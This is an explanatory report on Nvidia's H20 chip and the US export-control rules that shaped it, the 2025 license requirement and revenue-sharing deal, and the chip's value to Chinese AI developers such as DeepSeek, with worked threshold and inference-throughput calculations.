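# The 2025 H20 chip licensing reversal and revenue-sharing deal

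## What was the H20, and why could it be sold to China until April 2025?

The H20 is a data-center chip for artificial intelligence (AI) that the American company Nvidia designed for customers in China. Nvidia set the chip's computing power just below the level at which US export rules required government permission, and Chinese technology companies bought it in large numbers through 2024 and early 2025. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a license for these sales. It reversed course in July, and in August President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed sales to China of the H20 and AMD's counterpart, the MI308. The Chinese government then discouraged the country's companies from buying, and Nvidia reported only about $60 million of H20 revenue under the licenses. In December 2025 Trump announced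 a larger arrangement for a more powerful Nvidia chip, the H200.

### What an AI chip does

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is essentially a very large collection of numbers. Companies set those numbers through training, in which they repeatedly run enormous amounts of text or other data through the model, measure its errors and adjust the numbers, often using thousands of chips at once. They then run the finished model to produce answers, which is called inference. Both jobs consist mostly of multiplications and additions. AI chips, which the industry also calls GPUs (graphics processing units) after their original use, do huge numbers of these calculations in parallel.

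Computing power is how many such steps a chip can do per second, and training depends heavily on it. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read its own memory. It often limits inference, because the chip has to read the model's numbers again for each new word or word fragment.

The H20 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, as do the H100 and H200. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores* cites a benchmark entry showing 78 active processor blocks, compared with 132 in the fastest H100. But the H20 has more memory than the H100, at 96 gigabytes, and reads it faster, at 4.0 terabytes per second. Somala's *Ban the H20* lists 80 gigabytes and 3.4 terabytes per second for the H100. These specifications made the H20 slow for training but good for inference.

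### How Washington controls a chip made in Taiwan

An export license is government permission to send a particular item to a particular place or customer. Most American exports don't need one. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives the president authority over exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), BIS keeps a list of controlled items, and whether an exporter needs a license depends on why the item is controlled and where it is going. For some items and destinations, BIS reviews applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it refuses them by default. Some lawyers regard this as effectively a ban.

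TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) makes Nvidia's Hopper chips, so a chip can reach a buyer in Shenzhen without entering the United States, but it is still subject to American law. ECRA covers items subject to US jurisdiction whether an American or a foreigner ships them, and a foreign-made product falls under US controls if it contains more than a minimal share of American content. BIS also has "foreign direct product" rules, which extend its controls to goods made abroad with certain American technology or software, or in plants that depend on such technology. It added one for advanced computing in October 2022. The H20 could go to China without a license because of its performance figures, not because it was outside US jurisdiction.

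### The 2022 limits, the A800 and the H800

The Bureau of Industry and Security set the first limits on October 7, 2022, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. The agency wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design and test weapons, including nuclear and hypersonic ones, and monitor its citizens. It would review most license applications for the listed chips under a presumption of denial.

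The 2022 limits covered a chip only if it met both of two conditions. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and it had to score at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance. The score is the number of operations the chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers in the calculation. Multiplying by bit length allows speeds on short, less precise numbers to be compared with speeds on longer ones. For example, 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both score 4,800.

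The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a company could escape it by lowering either figure. Nvidia lowered the data-exchange rate. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), US officials had assumed that a chip built to fit the limits would take years to develop. They did not know that Nvidia builds electrical fuses into its chips to switch off defective parts after manufacture. Nvidia blew fuses on its A100 chip to slow the connection to other chips, left its computing power unchanged, and sold the result in China as the A800. The H800, a version of the newer H100, required minor re-engineering.

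The A800 and H800 were close enough to the originals that, according to reporting that CSIS cites, Chinese buyers had almost no reason to smuggle chips on a large scale while both remained legal. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not act until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China in the twelve months to the end of that October exceeded $9 billion, including some chips with little use in AI.

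### The October 2023 rule, and the arithmetic of the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the data-exchange condition, which ended legal sales of the A800 and H800. It kept the limit of 4,800 for computing power, which it renamed "total processing performance". It also added a measure called performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. Without this measure, companies could have got around the limit by building small, efficient chips that each stayed under it and connecting more of them.

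The rule has two tiers. Data-center chips in the upper tier need a license for export to China, and applications face a presumption of denial. The lower tier covers chips that BIS considered less powerful but still usable by a well-funded buyer to train large AI systems. Exporters could send these to China under a license exception if they notified BIS first and the government raised no objection during a 25-day review.

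The formula for total processing performance is:

2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length)

The 2 is there because data sheets count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. A data-sheet figure therefore already includes it. For the H20 that figure is 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, in the specifications that IFP, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes. So:

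296 × 8 = 2,368

The 16-bit figure, 148 trillion, leads to the same total (148 × 16 = 2,368). The silicon die measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives the density:

2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a total of 15,824. Dividing that total by the same area gives a density of 19.4. The trade outlet Chip Guest published the same two densities, 2.9 and 19.4, shortly before the H20's launch. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty text, uses 15,824 as its standard unit of computing capacity.

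| Condition in the October 2023 rule | H20 (total 2,368; density 2.9) | H100 (total 15,824; density 19.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Upper tier: total of 4,800 or more | Not met | Met |
| Upper tier: total of 1,600 or more, and density of 5.92 or more | Not met: density too low | Met |
| Lower tier: total from 2,400 to below 4,800, and density from 1.6 to below 5.92 | Not met: total too low by 32 | Already in the upper tier |
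| Lower tier: total of 1,600 or more, and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Not met: density too low by 0.3 | Already in the upper tier |

The H20 narrowly missed the lower tier, as the third row shows. Its density lies well inside that row's range, but its total was a little over 1 percent below the minimum. If the chip had performed 300 trillion 8-bit operations per second instead of 296, Nvidia would have had to notify BIS before shipping it to China.

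The H20's large die also kept its density low, because BIS counts the whole area, including any part that Nvidia has switched off. With the same performance on a die of 740 square millimetres or less, the chip would have reached a density of 3.2 and fallen into the lower tier under the last row of the table.

None of the four conditions covers memory or the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia could therefore give the H20 a link speed of 900 gigabytes per second, 50% above the 2022 threshold, without affecting its legal status. Nvidia had reduced the A800's link speed and kept its computing power, but for the H20 it reduced computing power instead and kept the links fast.

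BIS announced the new rule on October 17, 2023. By November 9, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) had reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that Nvidia already had samples of the H20 and two smaller chips, the L20 and L2, and would begin mass production within a month. They wrote that Nvidia was "perfectly straddling the line" on performance and density.

The H20 was just below the limit but far below the H100, which has 6.7 times its computing power as the rule measures it. Such a gap tends to widen because the thresholds stay fixed while new chips improve. Del Sozzo (2026) found that the 16-bit computing power of Nvidia's best chip of each year grew by 68.7 percent annually between 2007 and 2025, doubling roughly every 16 months. Memory bandwidth grew by 29.6 percent annually.

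The H20 was still subject to one restriction, a rule that forbade unlicensed exports of even ordinary chips for use in a Chinese "supercomputer", which BIS defines by computing power within a given volume of space. This rule became relevant in April 2025.

### Sales before April 2025

The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia produced more than a million H20s in 2024. Somala, who cites this estimate, says most of them probably went to China. At IFP's assumed average price of roughly $12,000, a million chips would sell for about $12 billion. These are outside estimates, and both Somala and IFP were arguing for a ban on the chip, but there is little doubt that sales were growing. The analyst Claus Aasholm, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's defeatured H20 GPUs sell surprisingly well in China*, put the growth in H20 sales at 50 percent every quarter.

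*Nvidia says America's trade war with China is hurting revenue* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that in February 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said China made up about 15 percent of the company's revenue and that sales there were half of what they had been before the export controls. The halving makes sense only if he meant China's share of revenue. Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $39.3 billion, and 15 percent of that is nearly $6 billion in three months, compared with about $9 billion for a whole year under the 2022 rule. China had become a smaller part of a much larger company, but it still brought in a lot of revenue. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, expected China's share to stay the same "absent any change in regulations".

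Demand for the H20 was rising at the time because of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. CSIS judged the company's models broadly comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024. Within a week of R1's release, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of market value in one day.

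DeepSeek's efficient models immediately increased demand for chips in China, although investors had feared that such models would reduce it. Anyone could download the models, and the Chinese companies that adopted them needed chips to run them. The H20 suited that job and was legal to sell in China. By early April, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s. IFP estimated that this sum would buy about 1.3 million chips, in addition to the roughly one million it believed were already in the country. Many of the chips had not been delivered when the US government intervened.

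### Timeline

- **April 2025:** The US government tells Nvidia that it needs a license to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covers AMD's MI308.
- **July 2025:** The administration reverses course and prepares to grant licenses.
- **August 2025:** President Trump announces that Nvidia and AMD will pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from the licensed sales.
- **Second half of 2025:** Beijing discourages purchases of the H20. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), published in December, describes the Chinese measures as an import ban.
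- **November 2025:** The Trump administration decides against exports to China of a chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.
- **December 2025:** Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China in return for a 25 percent payment, and that the same approach will apply to AMD, Intel and others.
- **January 14, 2026:** Trump imposes a 25 percent import tariff on certain advanced chips, including the H200, with broad exemptions for chips that stay in the United States. The legal basis is Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president adjust imports that threaten national security.
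- **January 15, 2026:** BIS replaces the presumption of denial for the H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review, and requires a laboratory in the United States to test the chips before they go to China.
- **January 2026:** Two Nvidia shareholders sue the company in Delaware for access to its records on the H200 arrangement.
- **March 23, 2026:** The Congressional Research Service publishes a legal analysis of the 25 percent charge. It calls the charge's basis in the trade and export-control statutes debatable, and its standing under the Constitution's ban on export taxes uncertain.

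## How useful was the H20 for advanced AI?

The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's computing power, but it is slightly faster at inference when serving one user. With hundreds of users, the H100 can produce several times as much text. People in the industry have described the H20 as the faster chip for inference since November 2023, before mass production began, when Patel and colleagues wrote that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was over 20 percent faster than the H100 at running language models. In April 2025, IFP used that figure without conditions to argue for blocking the chip, while Somala applied it only to "low batch sizes", meaning few users at once.

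### One user at a time

For each token (a word or a piece of a word) that a model writes, the chip has to read the model's numbers, called weights, and the stored data about the conversation so far. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the calculations at only one to two operations per byte read. In the time it takes to read one byte, an H20 can do about 74 operations and an H100 about 590. With a single user, both chips therefore spend nearly all their time waiting for data from memory, and most of the computing power that Nvidia removed from the H20 would have sat idle.

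Take a model with 70 billion weights in 8-bit form. Each weight fills one byte, so the whole model takes up 70 gigabytes, and the chip has to read all of it for every token:

H20: 70 GB ÷ 4.0 TB per second = 17.5 milliseconds per token, or 57 tokens per second

H100: 70 GB ÷ 3.35 TB per second = 20.9 milliseconds per token, or 48 tokens per second

The H20 comes out about 20 percent ahead, simply because its memory is about 20 percent faster.

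Real systems fall short of these speeds. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) measured models of 7 to 8 billion weights serving one user and found that the H100 ran at 19 to 31 percent of the speed its memory would allow. Much of the lost time was spent starting each small step of the calculation. These delays would be similar on an H20, so its real advantage over the H100 with one user was probably below 20 percent. Larger models take longer to read from memory, so the delays would take up a smaller share of their running time.

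### Many users at once

Companies that offer AI models to the public process users' requests in batches. The chip reads each weight once for the whole batch, so adding users doesn't lengthen the reading time, but it does add calculations. Each token requires about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, or about 140 billion for the 70-billion-weight model. The H20 takes 0.47 milliseconds to perform these operations, and the H100 takes 0.07.

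Ignoring stored context, an H20 serving about 37 users at once spends as much time calculating as reading from memory. With more users, computing power limits its speed. The H100 reaches that point at about 295 users.

| Users at once | H20: time per token | H20: total tokens per second | H100: time per token | H100: total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 ms | 57 | 20.9 ms | 48 |
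| 37 | 17.5 ms | 2,100 | 20.9 ms | 1,800 |
| 100 | 47 ms | 2,100 | 20.9 ms | 4,800 |
| 295 | 140 ms | 2,100 | 20.9 ms | 14,100 |

The H20 loses its lead over the H100 at about 44 users. By then its total output has stopped rising at 2,100 tokens per second, and each additional user only makes the others wait longer. At 295 users the H100 produces 6.7 times as much as the H20, which is the full ratio of the two chips' computing power.

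The H20 is also slow at processing a prompt. The system has the whole prompt from the start and can process its tokens together, so even a single long prompt behaves like a large batch. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) calculates that a DeepSeek-type model on 16 chips, each running at half its peak speed, would need at least 256 milliseconds to process an 8,000-token prompt on H20s and at least 38 or so on H100s.

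DeepSeek's models suit the H20 better than the 70-billion-weight example does. Their "mixture of experts" design sends each token through only a small part of the model, 37 billion of 671 billion weights. Different users' tokens use different parts, so the chips still read most of the model for a large batch, but they do far fewer calculations per token. Liu estimates that this raises the number of users at which computing power becomes the limit from 37 to about 670. Including the calculations on 8,000 tokens of stored context lowers that number to about 225.

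### What long contexts change

Batching works because all users share the same weights. *MegaScale-Infer* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from TikTok's owner ByteDance and Peking University, explains that the chip has to read the stored context of each user's conversation separately, so batching doesn't reduce that part of the work. Memory bandwidth therefore matters more as contexts get longer, even with many users.

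Stored context also takes up memory. Suppose each user of the 70-billion-weight model has a long conversation that fills 2 gigabytes. After loading the model, an H20 has 26 gigabytes left, enough for 13 users, and an H100 has 10, enough for five. Either chip can read its entire memory in about 24 milliseconds, so the H20 would produce around 540 tokens per second and the H100 around 210. Most of that gap comes from fitting a large model onto a single chip. If the operator spreads the model over a server with eight chips, both types have plenty of memory left, and the H20 would be only about 20 percent faster by the same arithmetic.

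DeepSeek reduced the H20's memory advantage with a technique called multi-head latent attention, which according to Somala shrinks the stored context by more than 90 percent. Computing power then limits performance more often with short and medium contexts, which favors the H100. With very long contexts, performance still depends on memory.

### Measured speeds

The best public test of the H20 comes from Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company. In *Together with SGLang*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran DeepSeek-R1 on servers with eight H20s each. Each server could process 16,500 input tokens per second or generate 5,700 output tokens per second. LMSYS, a research group associated with the open-source inference software SGLang, tested the H100 in *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025). Each eight-chip server processed 52,300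 input tokens per second and generated 22,300 output tokens per second.

The H100 servers were thus about three times as fast at reading and four times as fast at writing. The comparison is rough because the H20 test used prompts twice as long, which counts against the H20, but also had the benefit of software four months newer. Correcting for either difference would probably not make the H20 faster at writing.

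Ant's figures also show the H20 running short of computing power. With 12 requests per chip, each H20 generated 423 tokens per second. With 48 requests per chip and slightly different settings, it generated 714, only 1.7 times as many for four times the load.

The H20's lower price made up for much of this. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues put the price of the older H800 at 2.9 times that of an H20. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's H800s generated an average of 1,850 tokens per second each, 2.6 times Ant's best figure for the H20. A buyer therefore got about the same text output for the same money with either chip, but the H800 was better value for processing prompts or training models.

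The H20 was still useful for serving large models in 2026. That August, LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* described H20s as still "widely deployed". The engineers ran DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on eight H20s of a later version with 141 gigabytes of memory. They reached 271 tokens per second for a single user, compared with 383.7 reported for Nvidia's much newer B300. The B300's 42 percent lead is much closer to its advantage in memory bandwidth, which is 1.67 times the H20's, than to its advantage in peak computing power, which is about 46 times the H20's at the number formats used in the comparison.

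### Why inference mattered for building models

US export controls originally targeted training, but IFP and Somala argued in early 2025 that training and inference were no longer separate. A chip that was good at inference and bad at training would have been fairly safe to sell if inference only meant answering customers' questions.

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the most visible change. Their answers tend to improve as they write out more intermediate steps, so a lab with more inference capacity can get better results from the same model.

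Developers also use inference during training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and so is generating synthetic data, which is training material that a model writes. Somala described a loop in which reasoning models write good examples, developers use the examples to train a stronger base model, and they then build a better reasoning model from it. Somala also expected AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, and automated AI research to increase demand for inference.

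The software for serving and training models also overlaps. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026) announced launch-day support for both serving the model and training it further with reinforcement learning, in a package that included SGLang.

Estimates suggested that inference was a growing share of AI computing. Nvidia's Jensen Huang estimated in February 2024 that inference accounted for 40 percent of customers' use of its chips, up from about 10 percent in 2016. CSIS cites a Barclays forecast that inference would make up 70 percent of demand for AI computing by 2026.

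The argument that inference helps to build models is sound, but the 20 percent figure supports it only weakly. A laboratory generating training data can run very large batches because nobody is waiting for an answer, and the H20 performs worst with large batches. Long reasoning favors the H20 because it creates long contexts. Which effect is larger depends on the model and the length of its output.

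The relative size of China's H20 purchases also depends on the measure used. IFP described the orders of early 2025, about 1.3 million chips, as more than six times the size of Colossus, the cluster of 200,000 H100s built by Elon Musk's company xAI. That comparison is by number of chips. The H20s ordered roughly equal one Colossus in computing power and nearly eight in memory bandwidth.

Training on H20s was slow but possible. IFP pointed to a Tencent code repository that mentions H20s in connection with training the company's Hunyuan-Large model. The repository's instructions cover only fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage, so they do not establish that Tencent trained the whole model on H20s.

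### The H20 and Huawei's Ascend 910C in 2025

The H20's usefulness to Chinese companies also depended on what else they could buy. The best domestic option in 2025 was Huawei's Ascend 910C. The standard estimate was that it delivered about 60 percent of the H100's inference performance. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* attributes this estimate to DeepSeek researchers, and CSIS says DeepSeek reportedly reached it in its own evaluation.

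The H20's speed advantage over the 910C is less certain than the Washington debate assumed. IFP concluded that the H20 was far ahead by combining the 60 percent figure with the 20 percent claim, which together would make the 910C half as fast as an H20. But the 20 percent applies to small batches, and it is unclear what load the 60 percent refers to. If the 910C maintained 60 percent of the H100's speed under heavy load, it would beat the H20, which managed only about a quarter in the tests above.

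By August 2025 Huawei could run commercial services on its Ascend 910C chip. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) reports that a production system of 16 Ascend 910C servers took an average of 34.8 milliseconds per token. On H20s, Ant Group offered its internal customers limits of 30, 50 or 70 milliseconds per token.

Software was a bigger problem for Huawei. Developers had written most AI programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving them to Huawei's equivalent, CANN, took a lot of work. Unnamed industry sources told CSIS that DeepSeek had a very low opinion of CANN and thought a workable alternative to Nvidia was years away. DeepSeek also reportedly found the Ascend chips unattractive for training.

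Nvidia had a clear advantage in volume. Huawei planned to make 100,000 of the 910C and 300,000 of the older 910B in 2025, according to Somala. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* gives the same total of 400,000 and adds that the supply was split among many developers and prone to defects. A 910C consists of two 910B dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing), so the plan was equivalent to 250,000 910Cs. The H20 orders of early 2025 alone were about five times as large.

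Huawei also had a stockpile. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B dies for Huawei's shell companies, in violation of US export controls. That would be enough for a million 910Cs, or about 750,000 if, as industry sources said, a quarter fail during assembly. Once those ran out, Huawei would depend on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. CSIS's sources said only 20 percent of the 910B dies that SMIC made were fully functional. The *Financial Times* reported 40 percent. All of these figures rest on anonymous sources, but even the most favorable of them leave Huawei well short of Nvidia's volume in 2025. (Chinese supply in 2026 comes up later, with Beijing's reasons for discouraging H20 purchases.)

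### Did a shortage of chips hold DeepSeek back?

The best-known evidence comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in a July 2024 interview that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Liang has also said that Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power for the same results. Liang is in a position to know, but the H20 was legal to buy at the time of the interview, so the complaint about bans must have mainly concerned better chips. It shows that export controls hurt DeepSeek, but is little evidence of what losing the H20 would do.

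DeepSeek's service also had outages after the release of R1, and the company temporarily had to stop accepting new users. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thought a lack of computing capacity was far more likely. That explanation is plausible given how fast the app was growing, but it is still an inference.

The number of chips DeepSeek had is uncertain. The company says it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company had at least 30,000 H20s, 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and 10,000 older A100s. If that is right, H20s made up 60 percent of their Hopper chips but less than a fifth of those chips' computing power, and would have mattered much more for serving users than for training.

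The delay of R2, the planned successor to R1, is harder to interpret because the reports all rely on unnamed sources. On June 26, 2025, The Information published "DeepSeek's Progress Stalled by U.S. Export Controls". Reuters' *DeepSeek's R2 AI Model Could Create Too Much Demand for Nvidia Chips* (2025) summarized the story, reporting that DeepSeek had planned to release R2 in May but Liang was not satisfied with its performance. In that summary, the H20 shortage threatened R2's adoption after release, because the cloud companies hosting it might not have enough chips. This is a weaker claim than the headline's, that export controls had stalled DeepSeek's progress. The Decoder's *Deepseek's R2 is reportedly delayed as US export controls create a shortage* noted that an update to R1 in late May had brought DeepSeek back level with the top models from OpenAI and Google.

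In August, the *Financial Times* published a different explanation for R2's delay, citing three people familiar with the matter. Chinese regulators had encouraged DeepSeek to move from Nvidia to Huawei chips, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run for R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. The three people called this the main reason for the delay and said DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference, according to *DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues* (2025).

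Both accounts could be true. In the first, Washington's controls limited how widely companies could use R2, while in the second, DeepSeek lost months of training time because Beijing pressed it to use domestic chips. The second account also suggests that access to the H20 was not the main constraint on R2's development, since DeepSeek still had Nvidia chips to return to.

DeepSeek kept releasing models throughout. V3.1 came out in August 2025 and was optimized for Chinese chips, according to *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5* (Goldman, 2025). V4 followed in April 2026, and its Pro version has more than twice as many weights as R1. DeepSeek evidently had enough computing power to train a much larger model, though it might have done so sooner with more chips.

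In the July 2024 interview, Liang said DeepSeek had no short-term plans to raise money. In June 2026 it closed its first funding round, worth more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), two people with direct knowledge of the deal told The Information. The outlet also reported that DeepSeek's revenue had reached $70 million as of July, a tenfold jump from 2025. More customers mean more inference, and DeepSeek now has far more money to spend on chips for it, though it needs Washington and Beijing to let it buy them.

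## Why did the government require a license in April 2025?

The US government told Nvidia it was restricting the H20 because the chip might end up in a supercomputer in China. Nvidia made that reason public in a filing on April 15, 2025. The Commerce Department confirmed the new license requirement the same day, but its statement did not mention supercomputers. The concern had some basis, but the supercomputer rule was probably also the quickest legal way to stop sales of a chip that had become valuable for other reasons.

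### The orders and the Mar-a-Lago dinner

Chinese companies expected a restriction and were buying H20 chips ahead of it. On April 2, The Information reported $16 billion of orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which IFP estimated at about 1.33 million chips. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Nvidia had taken $18 billion of H20 orders since the start of the year, according to *Nvidia kept some China customers in the dark* (The Financial Express, 2025).

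Most of these chips had not shipped. Nvidia later reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion between January 27 and April 9, which is roughly 380,000 chips at IFP's assumed price of $12,000 each. If those sales filled part of the same orders, about 950,000 of the 1.3 million chips were still pending.

On April 9, NPR reported that Jensen Huang had attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Trump's Florida club the previous Friday (Feng and Allyn, 2025, *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*). Two anonymous sources with knowledge of the plan said that restrictions on the H20 had been in the works for months and could have taken effect that week, but that the White House put them on hold after the dinner. Only one said that the change came after Nvidia promised new investment in American AI data centers. It was unclear whether Huang had spoken to Trump at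 the event.

A third anonymous source instead attributed the delays to a staff shortage at BIS, which had lost several senior officials in February.

On the day NPR published this story, the government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a license, so any pause lasted five days at most. The White House may have changed its mind twice within a week, or it may have shelved a published regulation while BIS went ahead with a private notice. In the second case, NPR's sources could have been right about the regulation but unaware of the notice.

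The reported investment promise did not keep the H20 free of restrictions for long. On April 14, Nvidia announced that it and its partners planned to build up to $500 billion worth of AI servers in the United States over four years. The government told Nvidia the same day that the license requirement would stay in place indefinitely.

### What the notice covered

The most detailed public account of the notice is Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a report American companies file when something important to investors happens. Nvidia wrote that the requirement applied to the H20 and "any other circuits achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Interconnect bandwidth is the speed of a chip's links to other chips. Nvidia did not explain how the government would combine the two figures.

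The October 2023 limits had not covered the speed of a chip's memory or links, so Nvidia had been able to comply by cutting computing power alone. Cutting it further would not help under the April notice. Nvidia would have to slow down the memory and links, which were the chip's main attractions. "We cannot reduce Hopper further to comply," Huang told investors in May, on Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

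The requirement covered exports to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and to the other countries in BIS's group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo. It also covered exports to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those places, so a Chinese company could not avoid the requirement by having the chips delivered to a data center in a third country.

Nvidia wrote in its filing that the government required the license to address the risk that the chips "may be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China". IFP made a stronger claim in an editor's note, writing that the government had told Nvidia that H20 exports violated the supercomputer restrictions. Nvidia's filing describes a risk of future use and mentions no violation by the company or its customers.

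AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025) describes a license requirement for the MI308 that covers the same destinations, but gives no reason. Nellis and Freifeld report in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that a Commerce Department spokesperson named the H20, the MI308 and "their equivalents", and cited a presidential directive "to safeguard our national and economic security".

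Nvidia disclosed the notice six days after receiving it. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that the company did not warn at least some of its major customers during that time. Large Chinese cloud companies were still expecting H20 deliveries by the end of the year, and Nvidia's own sales team in China did not appear to know about the notice. Nvidia declined to comment.

### The supercomputer rule and "is-informed" letters

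BIS introduced its supercomputer restrictions in October 2022, together with its first limits on AI chips. They are in section 744.23 of the export regulations, *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. Unlike most chip limits, which are based on a chip's capabilities, these restrictions depend on how the buyer uses it. They therefore apply to chips much weaker than the H20, including any that perform at least 8 trillion operations per second.

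BIS defines a supercomputer as a system with computing power of at least 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers or 100 petaflops on 64-bit numbers within a space of 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. The space is equivalent to about 6,400 square feet of floor with racks 6.5 feet high.

An exporter needs a license under this rule if it has "knowledge" that a chip is going to a supercomputer in China. Knowledge includes awareness that this is highly probable, and an exporter can't avoid the rule by deliberately ignoring warning signs. But a cloud company that orders 100,000 chips doesn't have to tell Nvidia how it will arrange them, so it is easy to dispute what Nvidia knew.

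A company cannot make that argument after it receives an is-informed letter. Without first publishing a regulation, BIS can notify a company that it needs a license for certain exports because there is "an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to" a supercomputer. The company must then apply for a license whatever it knows about the customer. The notice must come from the deputy assistant secretary for export administration or at that official's direction. If BIS gives it orally, a written version must follow within two working days.

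According to guidance from BIS (2024), each letter specifies the items it covers, how to apply for a license and the policy BIS will use to review applications. Shipping without a license can lead to administrative or criminal penalties. BIS can also send a milder "red flag" letter, which warns a company that a customer may have broken the rules. The company can still sell to that customer if it investigates and resolves the concern.

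The April notice was almost certainly an is-informed letter, although Nvidia's filing did not call it one. The phrase "used in, or diverted to" closely follows the regulation, and IFP, which had been calling for an is-informed letter, wrote that its recommendation was no longer necessary. The notice's scope fits less well, because Section 744.23 provides for notices about exports "to a certain end-user" and this one covered every customer in China. But BIS's 2024 guidance describes the power more broadly, as covering specific items going to specific "entities or destinations".

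BIS normally presumes it will deny applications for China under section 744.23. It reviews them case by case if a foreign-made product outside the rule does the same job, so Nvidia might have cited Huawei's chips. But BIS can set a separate review policy in an is-informed letter, and neither Nvidia nor AMD disclosed one in its April filing. Nellis and Freifeld wrote that it was unclear how many licenses, if any, the government would grant.

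### How many H20s make a supercomputer?

IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s would be enough:

200 petaflops = 200,000 trillion operations per second

200,000 ÷ 74 ≈ 2,703 chips

It then divided the orders by that number:

1,333,333 ÷ 2,703 ≈ 494 sites

The three Chinese buyers would have had to spread their chips over roughly 500 sites to stay within the rule. IFP considered this very unlikely because AI companies benefit from putting many chips in one place.

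The result depends on using 74 trillion operations per second as the H20's speed. That is its speed in TF32, a format Nvidia created for AI work. TF32 numbers take up 32 bits in memory, but the chip rounds them before multiplying, which makes it faster. For ordinary 32-bit numbers, IFP lists a speed of only 44 trillion. BIS's definition refers to "single-precision (32-bit)" performance, which usually means the ordinary format. On that reading, the threshold is about 4,500 chips and the orders would need about 300 sites.

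| | Using TF32 | Using ordinary 32-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| H20 speed, in trillions of operations per second | 74 | 44 |
| H20s needed to reach 200 petaflops | 2,703 | 4,546 |
| Sites needed for 1.33 million H20s | 494 | 294 |
| Space those H20s take up at each site | 15,300 cubic feet | about 26,000 cubic feet |

The last row uses IFP's assumptions of eight chips per server, four servers per rack and normal aisles between the racks. Either way, the chips fit easily into 41,600 cubic feet. IFP's main point therefore still holds after the change of format, since companies like Tencent are no more likely to build 300 small data centers than 500.

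But companies may not have needed separate sites. The definition counts computing power within a given space, so on a literal reading a company could stay under the limit in one large building by spacing out its racks. It would need about 2.7 times the normal space using the TF32 figure, or 1.6 times using the ordinary one. This would be inconvenient and lengthen the links between chips, but much easier than building hundreds of data centers.

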